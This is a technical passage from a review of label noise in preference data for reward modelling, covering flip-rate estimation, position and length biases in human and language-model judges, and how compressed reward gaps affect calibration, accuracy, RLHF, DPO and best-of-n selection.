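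*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's comparisons by response time, then trains a reward model to give larger reward gaps to comparisons that the same person answered faster. Only the order matters, so the method tolerates differences in speed between annotators. With a single comparison per annotator, it reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

In simulations, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on all the data while using 61% to 83% of it. Shuffling the response times removed much of the benefit. A competing method that assumed one formula linking response times to gaps did worse than Bradley–Terry because the simulated annotators worked at different speeds.

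Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times did not help on real data from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model responses, with four annotations per pair. They suspect that the recorded times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. Ranking pairs by agreement among the four annotators raised the score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Using the annotators' own strength ratings instead raised it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

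These results concern the size of preferences, and flips could mislead the method. If an annotator decides quickly but presses the wrong key, the method treats the fast label as strong evidence for the worse response. Flips also make agreement between annotators less reliable. Even if all four annotators prefer the same response, their labels are unanimous only 66% of the time at ε = 0.1.

### Rating responses against fixed thresholds

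Absolute ratings can supply the reference points that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) models people's reward for a response as a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, both of which can differ between responses. A large s means that opinions about the response vary widely. Multiplying every r and s by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every r, leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine r or s.

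Two rating questions are enough to determine both. Let t₁ and t₂ be two fixed thresholds, for instance "acceptable" and "good", and let z₁ and z₂ be the normal scores of the shares of people who place the response above each. (The normal score of a share is the point below which a standard normal distribution has that share of its probability.) Then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s z₁.

If the thresholds are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people call a response at least acceptable while 50% call it good, the normal scores are 1 and 0, so s = 1 and r = 1.

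Ratings of both responses in a pair can be used to predict how often people should prefer each one. If the ratings predict that 90% of people should prefer response a, but only 82% of the comparison labels favor it, the shortfall implies a flip rate of 10%. This works only if the ratings have no errors of their own. If slips reverse a tenth of the answers to each rating question, an 84% share for one answer becomes 77%, and the estimated spread of opinion, s, rises from 1 to 1.34 even though opinions haven't changed. The method also requires everyone to mean the same thing by "good".

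Fang and colleagues report better reward models and policies on four datasets with divided preferences. Their anchor labels came from other reward models or language models acting as judges, with thresholds set at fixed percentiles of the scores. The experiments support using anchors in training, but they don't show that human ratings are consistent enough to measure a flip rate.

### Choosing between the assumptions

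| Extra data | Assumption that replaces the missing information | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious pairs | Errors are equally common on ordinary pairs | Annotators slip more often on hard pairs |
| Repeats | Each person's view is fixed, and slips are independent | People waver, or remember their first answer |
| Abstentions | People without a preference say so | Everyone draws the line differently |
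| Response times | Gaps determine decision times in a known way | Reading time and caution vary |
| Ratings | Thresholds are shared, and ratings contain no slips | Slips look like differences of opinion |

Obvious pairs and repeats are the most practical for estimating a flip rate, because they need only a few hundred extra labels and their biases tend to run in opposite directions. Obvious pairs probably understate the error rate on ordinary pairs, while repeats overstate it if people waver. For example, if annotators get 6% of obvious pairs wrong, contradict themselves on 18% of repeats, and don't remember their earlier answers, the flip rate on ordinary pairs is probably between 6% and 10%. The upper figure is 10% because independent flips at that rate would produce contradictions on 18% of repeats.

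That range is narrow enough to correct moderate gaps but not large ones. For a pair with 80% of its labels on one side, the corrected gap is between 1.67 and 1.95, compared with 1.39 without correction. With 88% on one side, the corrected gap is between 2.61 and 3.66.

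## Asymmetric errors: presentation order, response traits and false rewards

The corrections described so far assume that errors are equally likely whichever response annotators prefer. Many real errors favor responses in a certain position or with a certain trait. For example, an annotator in a hurry may click the response on the left, or pick the longer one without reading either.

The two responses in a comparison have no natural order, however. An error that favours the first response helps a when a is shown first and b when b is. Errors can therefore be asymmetric only with respect to something that distinguishes the responses. If they favour a screen position and the order is random, the bias averages out and leaves symmetric noise. But if they favour a trait of the response, such as its length or the model that wrote it, the bias stays in the data and the fitted reward model gives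 higher rewards to responses with that trait.

### Errors that favour a screen position

Let u be the probability that a choice of the first response becomes a label for the second, and v the probability of the opposite error. Suppose annotators prefer a with probability p. The share of labels for a is then

(1 − u)p + v(1 − p) when a comes first, and

(1 − v)p + u(1 − p) when a comes second.

If each order is equally likely, the average is

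(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), with ε = (u + v)/2.

This is the formula for symmetric noise. With u = 0.05, v = 0.15 and a true gap of 2, p is 88.1%. Labels favour a 85.5% of the time when it comes first and 75.5% when it comes second. The average is 80.5%, the same as with symmetric flips at ε = 0.1, so the learned gap is again 1.42.

The share of labels that go to the first position gives a lower bound on the equivalent flip rate, ε = (u + v)/2. With random order, the truly preferred response comes first half the time, so the first position receives a share of ½ + (v − u)/2. This share differs from one half by |v − u|/2, which cannot exceed ε. A judge that picks the second response 60% of the time therefore has an equivalent flip rate of at least 10%, and the gaps learned from its labels cannot exceed 2.20.

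This bound assumes that position overrides clear preferences as often as weak ones. Position could instead act as a small advantage that matters only in close calls. If it adds b to the log-odds of the first response, the average preference probability over both orders is ½σ(Δ + b) + ½σ(Δ − b). For b = 1, small gaps are multiplied by 0.79, close to the 0.8 under 10% flips. But a gap of 8 becomes 7.57, compared with 2.19 under 10% flips. Large gaps lose at most log cosh b, which is 0.43 here, so the estimated gap has no ceiling.

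Yu analyses position bias in reinforcement learning from comparisons, assuming that with some probability λ the first item wins regardless of content. Yu proves that this adds a term to each action's credit that depends only on presentation order. Yu states that the expected update is unchanged if the order is unrelated to the actions, but this is true only of its direction, not its size. Labels decided by position replace informative ones, so the update is multiplied by 1 − λ, as it would be with a flip rate of λ/2.

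In Yu's experiments, positional errors at an overall rate of 25% barely affected the method, while independent flips at the same rate ruined it. Both kinds of error would halve the expected update, so their average effect does not explain the difference.

### Position bias in people and AI judges

People show little overall preference for either position in recent data. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users choose between answers from two anonymous language models. The first model won 49.94% of the time. They call this consistent with the dataset's balanced construction, so it is weaker evidence that people lack a position preference if the balance comes from how the curators assigned the positions. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which randomised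 the order, people also chose the second response almost exactly half the time.

An even split between left and right choices rules out only a net preference for one side. If half the annotators favor the left response and half favor the right, the split is still even, but their errors compress the estimated reward gaps.

Language models now supply many preference labels, and they are less even-handed judges. All three models in *Automated Concept Discovery* favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert human labels. The first response's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. If Qwen's errors are flips at constant rates, the reward gaps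 learned from its labels cannot exceed 1.44.

The direction of the bias depends on the judge and the task. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the average judge favoured the first position in every language and on every criterion. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite bias on a set of text summaries, where Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent answers on 908 comparisons. It chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points for the same model. A measurement from one task therefore doesn't reliably predict the flip rate on another.

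Judging each pair in both orders gives more information than the first position's share of wins. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they contradicted themselves by choosing the same position both times on 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. When the order is random, a pair decided by position gets the wrong label half the time. If position caused all the contradictions, at the same rate for every gap, the equivalent flip rates would therefore be 12% to 26.5%. However, soft choice can also cause contradictions, as it can when a pair is repeated in the same order.

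Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested had self-consistency scores above 0.95 but a position bias above 10 points. The repeat method in the previous section therefore has to reverse the order in the second presentation.

Random order makes errors symmetric within each pair, but not equally common across pairs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined language models choosing between texts, one of them written by a model. Position decided between 8% and 84% of items across 27 runs, with a median of 40%. For Llama 3.1 70B, it decided 72% of items on product descriptions that the model had written itself and 26% on the others. If half of each share is treated as a flip rate (36% and 13%), a true gap of 2 would shrink to 0.43 in the first group and 1.28 in the second. Such unequal compression can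 reverse rankings even though no single pair changes direction.

Position errors may be most common on close pairs, but accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the order didn't change the verdict, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it did. When swapping changes the verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so accuracy averaged over both orders must be 50%, however easy the pairs are. The study also used the judge's internal activations to predict which verdicts would change, which is better evidence that the error rate varies.

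### Errors that favour a trait

Suppose that exactly one response in a pair has some trait, such as being long. Let α be the flip rate when that response is better, and γ the flip rate when it is worse. Here "better" refers to the annotator's choice before any error. If annotators choose the response with the trait with probability p, its share of the labels is

q = (1 − α)p + γ(1 − p) = γ + (1 − α − γ)p.

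Random order does not help, because the trait moves with the response. Writing the result in terms of leads shows what has changed. If the response with the trait leads by m = 2p − 1 before the errors, it leads afterwards by

(γ − α) + (1 − α − γ)m.

The first term is a constant bonus for the trait. The second is what would remain under symmetric flips at the average rate (α + γ)/2.

With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.25, the errors have the same effect as symmetric flips at 15% followed by an extra ten percentage points of labels for the response with the trait. The table gives the learned gap, which is the log-odds of q, for different true gaps. A positive gap means that the response with the trait is better.

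| True gap | Annotators choosing the response with the trait | Labels favouring it | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 26.3% | −1.03 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 33.3% | −0.69 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 43.8% | −0.25 |
| −0.59 | 35.7% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 76.2% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 86.7% | 1.87 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.7% | 2.71 |

Two equally good responses get a learned gap of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. To find where the majority label changes sides, set q to one half and solve for p:

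p* = (½ − γ) / (1 − α − γ).

With these rates, p* is 0.25/0.70 ≈ 35.7%. The odds at this point are (½ − γ)/(½ − α), so the true gap there is

log[(1 − 2γ) / (1 − 2α)] = log(0.5/0.9) ≈ −0.59.

A response with the trait therefore wins the majority of labels even when it is up to 0.59 worse than the other response. Collecting more labels only makes this wrong result more certain. If α = γ, the crossing point is p* = ½, so symmetric flips never reverse the order of any pair. As γ approaches one half while α stays lower, the crossing point approaches zero, and the response with the trait wins however bad it is.

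There are now two different limits. The label share q always lies between γ and 1 − α, so learned gaps lie between

log(γ/(1 − γ)) = log(0.25/0.75) ≈ −1.10 and log((1 − α)/α) = log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94.

With these labels, the estimated reward of a long response can be at most 1.10 below that of a short one, however bad the long response is, but almost three times as far above it if the long response is very good.

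Errors of this kind can also exaggerate a gap. The learned gap equals the true gap when p = γ/(α + γ), which here is a gap of log 5 ≈ 1.61. If the response with the trait is better by less than that, its learned lead is too large.

### Biases that the fit absorbs as reward

Xing proves that a bias of this size need not show up as a poor fit. Suppose the attention multiplier β in Xing's model is the same for every pair, and the default tendency is the difference between the two responses' item scores, b. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the labels perfectly, and the learned reward of each response is β times its true reward plus its b. The log-odds still sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, so the loop test from the earlier section does not detect the bias.

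For example, let A be a long response with a true reward of 0, and let B and C be short responses with true rewards of 0.5 and 0. Suppose that length adds 1 to the log-odds of a long response over a short one, and that β = 1. The log-odds are then 0.5 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. The fit gives A a reward of 1, B 0.5 and C 0, so it wrongly ranks A above B. It still matches every label share, and the triangle formula estimates a flip rate of zero, because annotators who truly valued A at 1 would produce the same labels.

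Flips with rates α and γ don't add exactly the same amount to every log-odds, so the log-odds may not add up as a Bradley–Terry model requires, though the discrepancy may be tiny. For the same three responses, with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.25 for pairs of different length and symmetric flips at 15% for B against C, the log-odds are 0.057 for A over B, 0.346 for B over C and 0.405 for A over C. The first two sum to within 0.002 of the third, and detecting a discrepancy of that size at two standard errors would take about 12 million labels per pair. If B's true reward were 2 instead of 0.5, the discrepancy would be 0.09 and about 7,000 labels per pair would be enough.

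Swapping the order does not reveal a trait bias either. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) shows how a swap separates position from content, using verdicts scored from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"), where A and B are the positions. If a candidate's own advantage is q and the advantage of position A is b, the verdict is q + b when the candidate is in position A and −q + b when it is in position B. Half the difference between the two verdicts gives q, and half their sum gives b. Verdicts of +2 and −1, for instance, give q = 1.5 and b = 0.5. But an unearned advantage for length stays with the response when the order changes, so q includes both that advantage and real quality.

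Pairs that people consider tied are more informative. In *PRIMEAPE*, when annotators called a comparison a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. If the tied responses were exactly equal in quality, 68.7% would imply γ − α ≈ 0.37 and a learned gap of 0.79, almost twice the gap in the worked example. But annotators who called a tie may have slightly preferred the longer response, so part of that gap could be real.

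Other measurements of length bias are much lower. Norman and colleagues correlated the length difference between two responses with each judge's verdict and found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. GPT-4o-mini's was among the highest, at 0.0103. In *PRIMEAPE*, the same model favoured longer responses by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while two smaller models favoured them by about 2 points less than people did. The two studies use different tasks, languages and definitions of bias. Correlations so close to zero are still surprising, because a judge that simply agreed with people who like fuller answers should show some correlation.

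For human votes, the central problem is that a trait can be a sign of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues added answer traits to a Bradley–Terry ranking of 116 models, giving each trait its own effect on the log-odds, as in Xing's default. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in bold text with 11.0%. These effects are only 0.08 and 0.10 on the log-odds scale, but adjusting for all the traits in the analysis moved 36 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48.

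Zilinskas and colleagues do not call these effects errors, and they recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. A longer answer may be more complete, and comparisons with external benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measures ability better. Similarly, a positive weight on length in a reward model does not by itself show that annotators made mistakes. Removing the weight corrects the reward only if length has no value of its own.

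A preference for length can appear even without biased labels. When Wu swapped labels at random, the correlation between length and the learned reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. A model fit to unlimited data with half the labels swapped would give every response the same reward, so the 0.39 correlation must come from the network, its training or chance patterns in the data.

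### Is asymmetric noise equivalent to symmetric noise?

Nishimori and colleagues claim in their 2025 paper that the two kinds of noise are equivalent in reward modelling. If so, a method that withstands symmetric flips would also withstand the errors in the previous two subsections. Their noise model is the one used above for screen positions, with rates u and v that are both below one half. Let π be the share of comparisons in which annotators truly prefer the first response. According to their lemma, the expected loss is the same as under symmetric noise at the rate

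πu + (1 − π)v.

The proof starts from the fact that swapping the two responses and flipping the label leaves a reward model's loss unchanged, because the reward difference and the label both change sign. One can therefore imagine swapping each pair, along with its label, with probability one half. After the swaps, annotators prefer the first response in half the comparisons, and the error rate is the same for both kinds of label. In the paper's example, π = 0.8, u = 0 and v = 0.5, so the common error rate is 10%.

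The swaps make the two rates equal on average over the dataset, but not for each pair. Swapping a pair changes the order in which its responses are listed, but not which one the label favours. In the illustration, every error still falls on comparisons in which annotators preferred the response that was originally second, and half of those labels are wrong. Nishimori and colleagues prove robustness using a theorem from van Rooyen and colleagues that requires equal rates for each pair.

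A single pair is enough for a counterexample. Let the response with the trait always come first, with α = 0 and γ = 0.49, and let annotators prefer it 40% of the time. Its share of the labels is

0.4 + 0.49 × 0.6 = 69.4%.

Overall, 29.4% of the labels are flipped, the same rate the lemma gives. But symmetric flips at that rate would leave the response with 45.9% of the labels. The recorded majority favors the response even though the true majority is against it, whereas symmetric noise at any rate below one half would have kept it in the minority.

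The losses that Nishimori and colleagues recommend also fail on this pair. For these losses, ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) is a constant K, so the expected loss for a learned gap d is (2q − 1)ℓ(d) + (1 − q)K. Which response should score higher depends only on the sign of 2q − 1. The value of 2q − 1 is −0.2 for the true preferences but +0.388 for the recorded labels, so minimising the loss ranks the worse response first.

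Always listing one response first is an extreme case, and their guarantee about policies also assumes that every ordered pair can occur. The claim can still fail under this assumption. If the errors follow the position instead of the trait, at the same two rates, the response gets 69.4% of the labels when it comes first and 20.4% when it comes second. It wins a majority overall if it comes first more than about 60% of the time. With exactly random order it gets 44.9%, the same as under symmetric flips at 24.5%. The equivalence holds for position errors when the order is random, but it can fail when the order is related to the content.

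Nishimori and colleagues' own motivating example is an annotator who prefers GPT-4's responses to those of an older model regardless of quality. This bias depends on a trait of the response, so random order does not make the errors symmetric. If GPT-4 always wins, one of the error rates is 1, which is outside the range that the lemma allows. The experiments use only symmetric flips, so they do not test the claim either. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the noise does not depend on the particular pair, and that real errors often do.

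The abstract of the later journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), keeps the claim that asymmetric noise "can be effectively treated as symmetric noise" within the paper's framework.

Letting the flip rate vary from pair to pair is not enough to describe errors that favour a particular response trait. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate rate for each comparison from features such as the two responses' average length and the size of the difference in their lengths. They deliberately chose features that stay the same when the responses are swapped. Their model can therefore capture a higher error rate when lengths differ a lot, but not a tendency for errors to favour the longer response.

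For a given pair, their formula is ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With p = 40%, it ranges from 40% when no labels flip to 60% when all do, so no flip rate can produce the 69.4% in the counterexample.

### Correcting with two rates

If α and γ are known, a developer can build both into the predicted probability. For a pair in which one response has the trait, the model predicts that its share of the labels is

γ + (1 − α − γ)σ(d),

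where d is the estimated reward gap in its favour. In the worked example, a share of 60% then gives d = 0, as it should. With unlimited labels and the correct rates, the fit recovers every true gap.

Correcting for only the average error rate makes the false reward larger. A developer who measured errors of 5% and 25% on equal numbers of obvious pairs might average them and correct for symmetric flips at 15%. For two equally good responses, this raises the choice probability from 60% to (0.60 − 0.15)/0.70 = 64.3%. The estimated gap grows from 0.41 to 0.59 because the correction enlarges any lead, whether or not it reflects a difference in quality.

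Estimating the two rates separately requires pairs in which the long answer is clearly better than the short one, for α, and pairs in which it is clearly worse, for γ. About 475 labels for α and 1,875 for γ give standard errors of one percentage point.

In both kinds of pair, the difference in quality has to be large and known in advance. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to write legal documents at three levels of quality, so the intended order did not depend on anyone's preferences. Attorneys' comparisons scored only 0.669 for agreement with that order. These pairs are too close in quality for a flip rate to be measured directly, since many disagreements could be soft choice rather than flipped labels.

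Qu and colleagues correct the loss by weighting labels differently depending on which response they favor. If labels favoring the response with the trait get weight w₁ and labels favoring the other response get weight w₂, the learned gap changes by log(w₁/w₂). For equally good responses in the worked example, a w₁ to w₂ ratio of 2 to 3 removes the false gap of 0.41. For other pairs, the right ratio depends on the unknown true gap, so Qu and colleagues train a small network to choose the weights.

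They train for consistency by translating the prompt into Chinese and back, leaving both responses unchanged, and looking for weights that make the model's preferences agree across the two versions. This may help with errors that depend on the wording of the prompt. But a model that prefers the longer response would prefer it in both versions, so its preferences could be consistent while it still falsely rewards length.

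## Effects on calibration, measured accuracy and the trained policy

Developers use a reward model to predict preferences, to choose among several responses and to train a policy. Some of these uses depend on the size of the reward gaps and others only on how the rewards rank the responses, so symmetric label flips harm some uses much more than others.

### Calibration to the flipped labels

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the comparisons in which it gives response a an 80% chance, a should win 80%. With unlimited labels, a Bradley–Terry fit that can match every pair is calibrated to the labels in its training data. If those labels contain flips, it predicts p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p where annotators choose the better response with probability p. It therefore understates how often they prefer that response by

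p − p̃ = ε(2p − 1).

The shortfall never exceeds ε. At ε = 0.1, it is 4.6 percentage points for a true gap of 1 and 9.6 points for a gap of 4.

When tested on new labels with the same flip rate, the distorted model appears well calibrated, while a model with the true reward gaps appears overconfident because it predicts 98.2% where only 88.6% of the labels agree. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, point out that adding test examples generally does not remove this measurement bias. In their experiments, adjusting a predictor to match noisy labels sometimes worsened its calibration to the true labels.

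If ε is known, the formula can be inverted:

p = (p̃ − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Hanada and Futami apply the same inversion to individual labels. With symmetric flips at ε = 0.1, a label favouring *a* counts as (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125 and a label favouring *b* counts as (0 − 0.1)/0.8 = −0.125. Suppose a model gives *a* an 80% chance in each of 1,000 comparisons, and 740 of the labels favour *a*. The corrected labels sum to 740 × 1.125 − 260 × 0.125 = 800, which matches the model's prediction, so the model is calibrated to the true preferences.

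An error in the assumed flip rate has only a small effect on the corrected probability. Hanada and Futami's bound divides the error by 1 − 2ε, so at a true flip rate of 0.1, an error of one percentage point shifts the probability by at most about 1.25 points. Converting the probability to a reward gap can greatly magnify this error when the probability is near 1, because the log-odds change very quickly there. The table shows the corrected gap for two pairs at the same true flip rate.

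| Assumed flip rate | Corrected gap, true gap 1 | Corrected gap, true gap 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.94 | 3.15 |
| 0.09 | 0.97 | 3.48 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.11 | 1.03 | 5.17 |
| 0.12 | 1.06 | no solution |

At an assumed noise rate of 0.12, the corrected probability for the second pair would exceed 100%. The correction also amplifies errors in the fitted model. If the model overestimates the compressed gap by 0.1, the corrected gap rises from 1 to 1.14 for the first pair and from 4 to 5.14 for the second.

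Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a network, divides all its log-odds by one number. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a version that uses a known noise level to choose this number from noisy validation labels. But a single number cannot undo uneven compression. Dividing by 0.8 corrects the smallest gaps, but it raises the compressed gap of 2.05 only to 2.56, which predicts 92.8% instead of 98.2%.

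Hanada and Futami also estimate unknown error rates from several annotators' labels for the same example. Their method assumes that each example has one true label and that error rates don't vary with the predicted probability. Preference data violate these assumptions because annotators can sincerely disagree, and do so most often on close pairs. The method would therefore count some sincere disagreement as error.

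Trained reward models may instead be overconfident, as networks that memorise individual labels tend to be. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrates open preference models for this reason. It uses histogram binning, which replaces all predictions in a range with the label frequency observed there. This corrects overconfidence relative to the labels, but if a tenth of those labels are flipped, the recalibrated model understates the strength of true preferences, as described above.

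### Accuracy on flipped test labels

Reward models are judged more often by accuracy than by calibration. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that reward models' calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with their benchmark accuracy.

Let a now stand for a model's accuracy on unflipped labels. If flips are independent of the model's mistakes, the model agrees with a recorded label either when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped. Measured accuracy is therefore

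a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

When 10% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.1), a true accuracy of 80% is measured as 74%, and a perfect model scores 90%. A two-point difference between models shrinks to 1.6 points. Estimating an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of one point takes 1,600 labels without flips and about 3,000 with them, even if the flip rate is known.

Correcting measured accuracy for flips does not give the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, because choices under Bradley–Terry are probabilistic and even unflipped labels sometimes contradict the true order. In the simulated data of Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of unflipped labels did so. A model that ranked every pair correctly would score 66.4% on those labels, and 63.1% after flips at a rate of 0.1.

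The formula preserves the order of models, so flipped labels are good enough for choosing between them. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove this for any number of classes and use it to decide when to stop training. On handwritten digits with symmetric label noise and cross-entropy loss, stopping at the best accuracy on noisy validation labels gave 88.4% accuracy on clean test labels, compared with 88.3% when the validation labels were clean and 34.2% when training ran to the end.

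Toner and Storkey also prove that no other kind of noise preserves the order of every set of models on every dataset. In one test, they chose the depth of a decision tree using labels with 42% asymmetric noise, and its clean accuracy was 18% below the best available. Neural networks did much better under other kinds of noise than this result suggests, which Toner and Storkey say their theory does not explain.

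Unequal flip rates are a realistic concern because noise in preference data typically depends on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). Suppose a test set has equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, with flip rates of 2% and 18%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% on easy pairs and 65% on hard ones averages 80%, but its measured accuracy against the noisy labels is 76.4%. A second model with a true accuracy of 82% on both has a measured accuracy of 75.6%, so it appears worse than the first even though it is better.

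One-sided label errors can raise the measured accuracy of a model that learns them. With the flip rates of 5% and 25% from the previous section, a long response whose true reward is 0.5 lower than a short one's wins 51.4% of the labels. On such pairs, a model that wrongly prefers the long response has higher measured accuracy than one that correctly prefers the short response.

Flips can also make a useful judge look unusable. *SCOPE* (2026) accepts a language model's verdict on a pair only if the model's confidence passes a threshold. The threshold was chosen using a set of labelled comparisons, with the aim of keeping the error rate among accepted verdicts to at most 10%. When up to 20% of the labels in that set were flipped, the error rate on clean test labels stayed below 10%, but the method accepted fewer verdicts. At 20%, it accepted almost none in many combinations of judge and benchmark.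 This is consistent with the accuracy formula, because a judge that is always right would appear to be wrong 20% of the time, twice the permitted rate.

### From compressed gaps to a policy

RLHF usually looks for a policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, β is the KL coefficient and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To find the optimum, define

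π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward of response y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is π*.

For two responses with a reward gap of Δ, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp(Δ/β).

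When two responses' rewards differ by Δ, the policy's odds of producing the higher-reward response over the other are exp(Δ/β) times the reference model's odds. If every gap shrinks by the same factor c, this multiplier becomes exp(cΔ/β), the same as using the true rewards with β/c in place of β. A developer can undo the change by multiplying β by c or dividing the rewards by c. At ε = 0.1, small gaps shrink by a factor of about 0.8, so β = 1 has the effect of β ≈ 1.25, and lowering β to about 0.8 corrects it.

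Large gaps shrink more, and no single value of β corrects them all. The table gives the policy's odds relative to the reference.

| True gap | No flips, β = 1 | Flips at ε = 0.1, β = 1 | Flips, β = 0.8 | Flips, β lowered to match a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 16 |
| 4 | 55 | 7.7 | 13 | 55 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 9.0 | 16 | 73 |

For a reward gap of 4, the odds fall from 55 to 7.7, and β = 0.8 raises them only to 13. Lowering β to about 0.51 restores them to 55 but makes the policy favour slightly better responses far too strongly.

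The loss is greatest for excellent responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Suppose 1% of its responses have a reward 4 higher than the rest. With β = 1 and the true rewards, the trained policy produces them 36% of the time. When label noise compresses the reward gap, this falls to 7%, or to 12% if β is lowered to 0.8.

### The same limit in direct preference optimisation

DPO fits the same gaps through the policy itself. As Chowdhury and colleagues show, the formula for the optimal policy can be solved for the reward:

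r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference between two rewards. DPO puts the trained policy in place of π* and uses the resulting difference as the reward gap in the logistic loss. With unlimited flipped labels for one pair, the loss is smallest where this difference equals the compressed gap g(Δ). The policy's odds relative to the reference are then exp(g(Δ)/β), exactly as when a reward model is trained first. However large the true gap, they cannot exceed

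((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β),

which is 9 for ε = 0.1 and β = 1, and about 16 for β = 0.8. One practical difference is that β is part of the DPO loss, so changing it means training the policy again, whereas a reward model can be reused with a new β.

With a small β, the limit matters less for responses that the reference policy produces often. Nishimori and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their language model experiments, which puts the limit at 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their true reward gap is 1, the optimal policy chooses the better one over the other more than 99.9% of the time, with or without flips. But if the better response is 10,000 times less likely than the other under the reference policy, the optimal policy chooses it 69% of the time without flips and 19% with them.

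### Picking the best of n responses

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n responses and returns the one with the highest predicted reward, so it uses the reward model only to rank them, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Compressing a reward gap of 8 to 2.19 therefore doesn't change which response is chosen, as long as the order of the scores stays the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-n, since it always selects the best candidate.

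Flips do harm if they change the ranking, which can happen when comparisons are unbalanced or features appear in gaps of different sizes. In the earlier example with four responses and three compared pairs, best-of-n would return B, whose true reward is 3.8, instead of A, whose true reward is 4. Drawing more responses makes it more likely that one has an inflated score. In Wu's experiments, the benefit of selection shrank as the flip rate rose. Compression alone cannot explain this, so the rankings must have deteriorated too.

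Some variants of best-of-n sampling depend on the scale of the rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a method that chooses randomly among the n candidates, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is a candidate's reward. Multiplying all rewards by a factor c < 1 has the same effect as raising λ to λ/c. With λ = 1 and two candidates whose true rewards differ by 4, the method picks the better response 98.2% of the time using the true rewards and 88.6% of the time using the compressed gap.

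### When the right ranking is enough

Nishimori and colleagues prove that policy training also guarantees some improvement if the learned reward ranks responses correctly. Their theorem assumes a finite set of responses, not all equally good, and a reference policy that gives each of them a positive probability. If the learned reward correctly orders every pair of responses with different true rewards, the optimal policy has a higher average true reward than the reference policy.

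The ratio w(y) = π*(y)/π_ref(y) averages 1 under the reference policy, so the change in average true reward equals the covariance, under that policy, between the true reward and w. Since w is proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the learned reward, w increases with r. If r ranks responses in the right order, w and the true reward rise together, so their covariance is positive and the average true reward increases.

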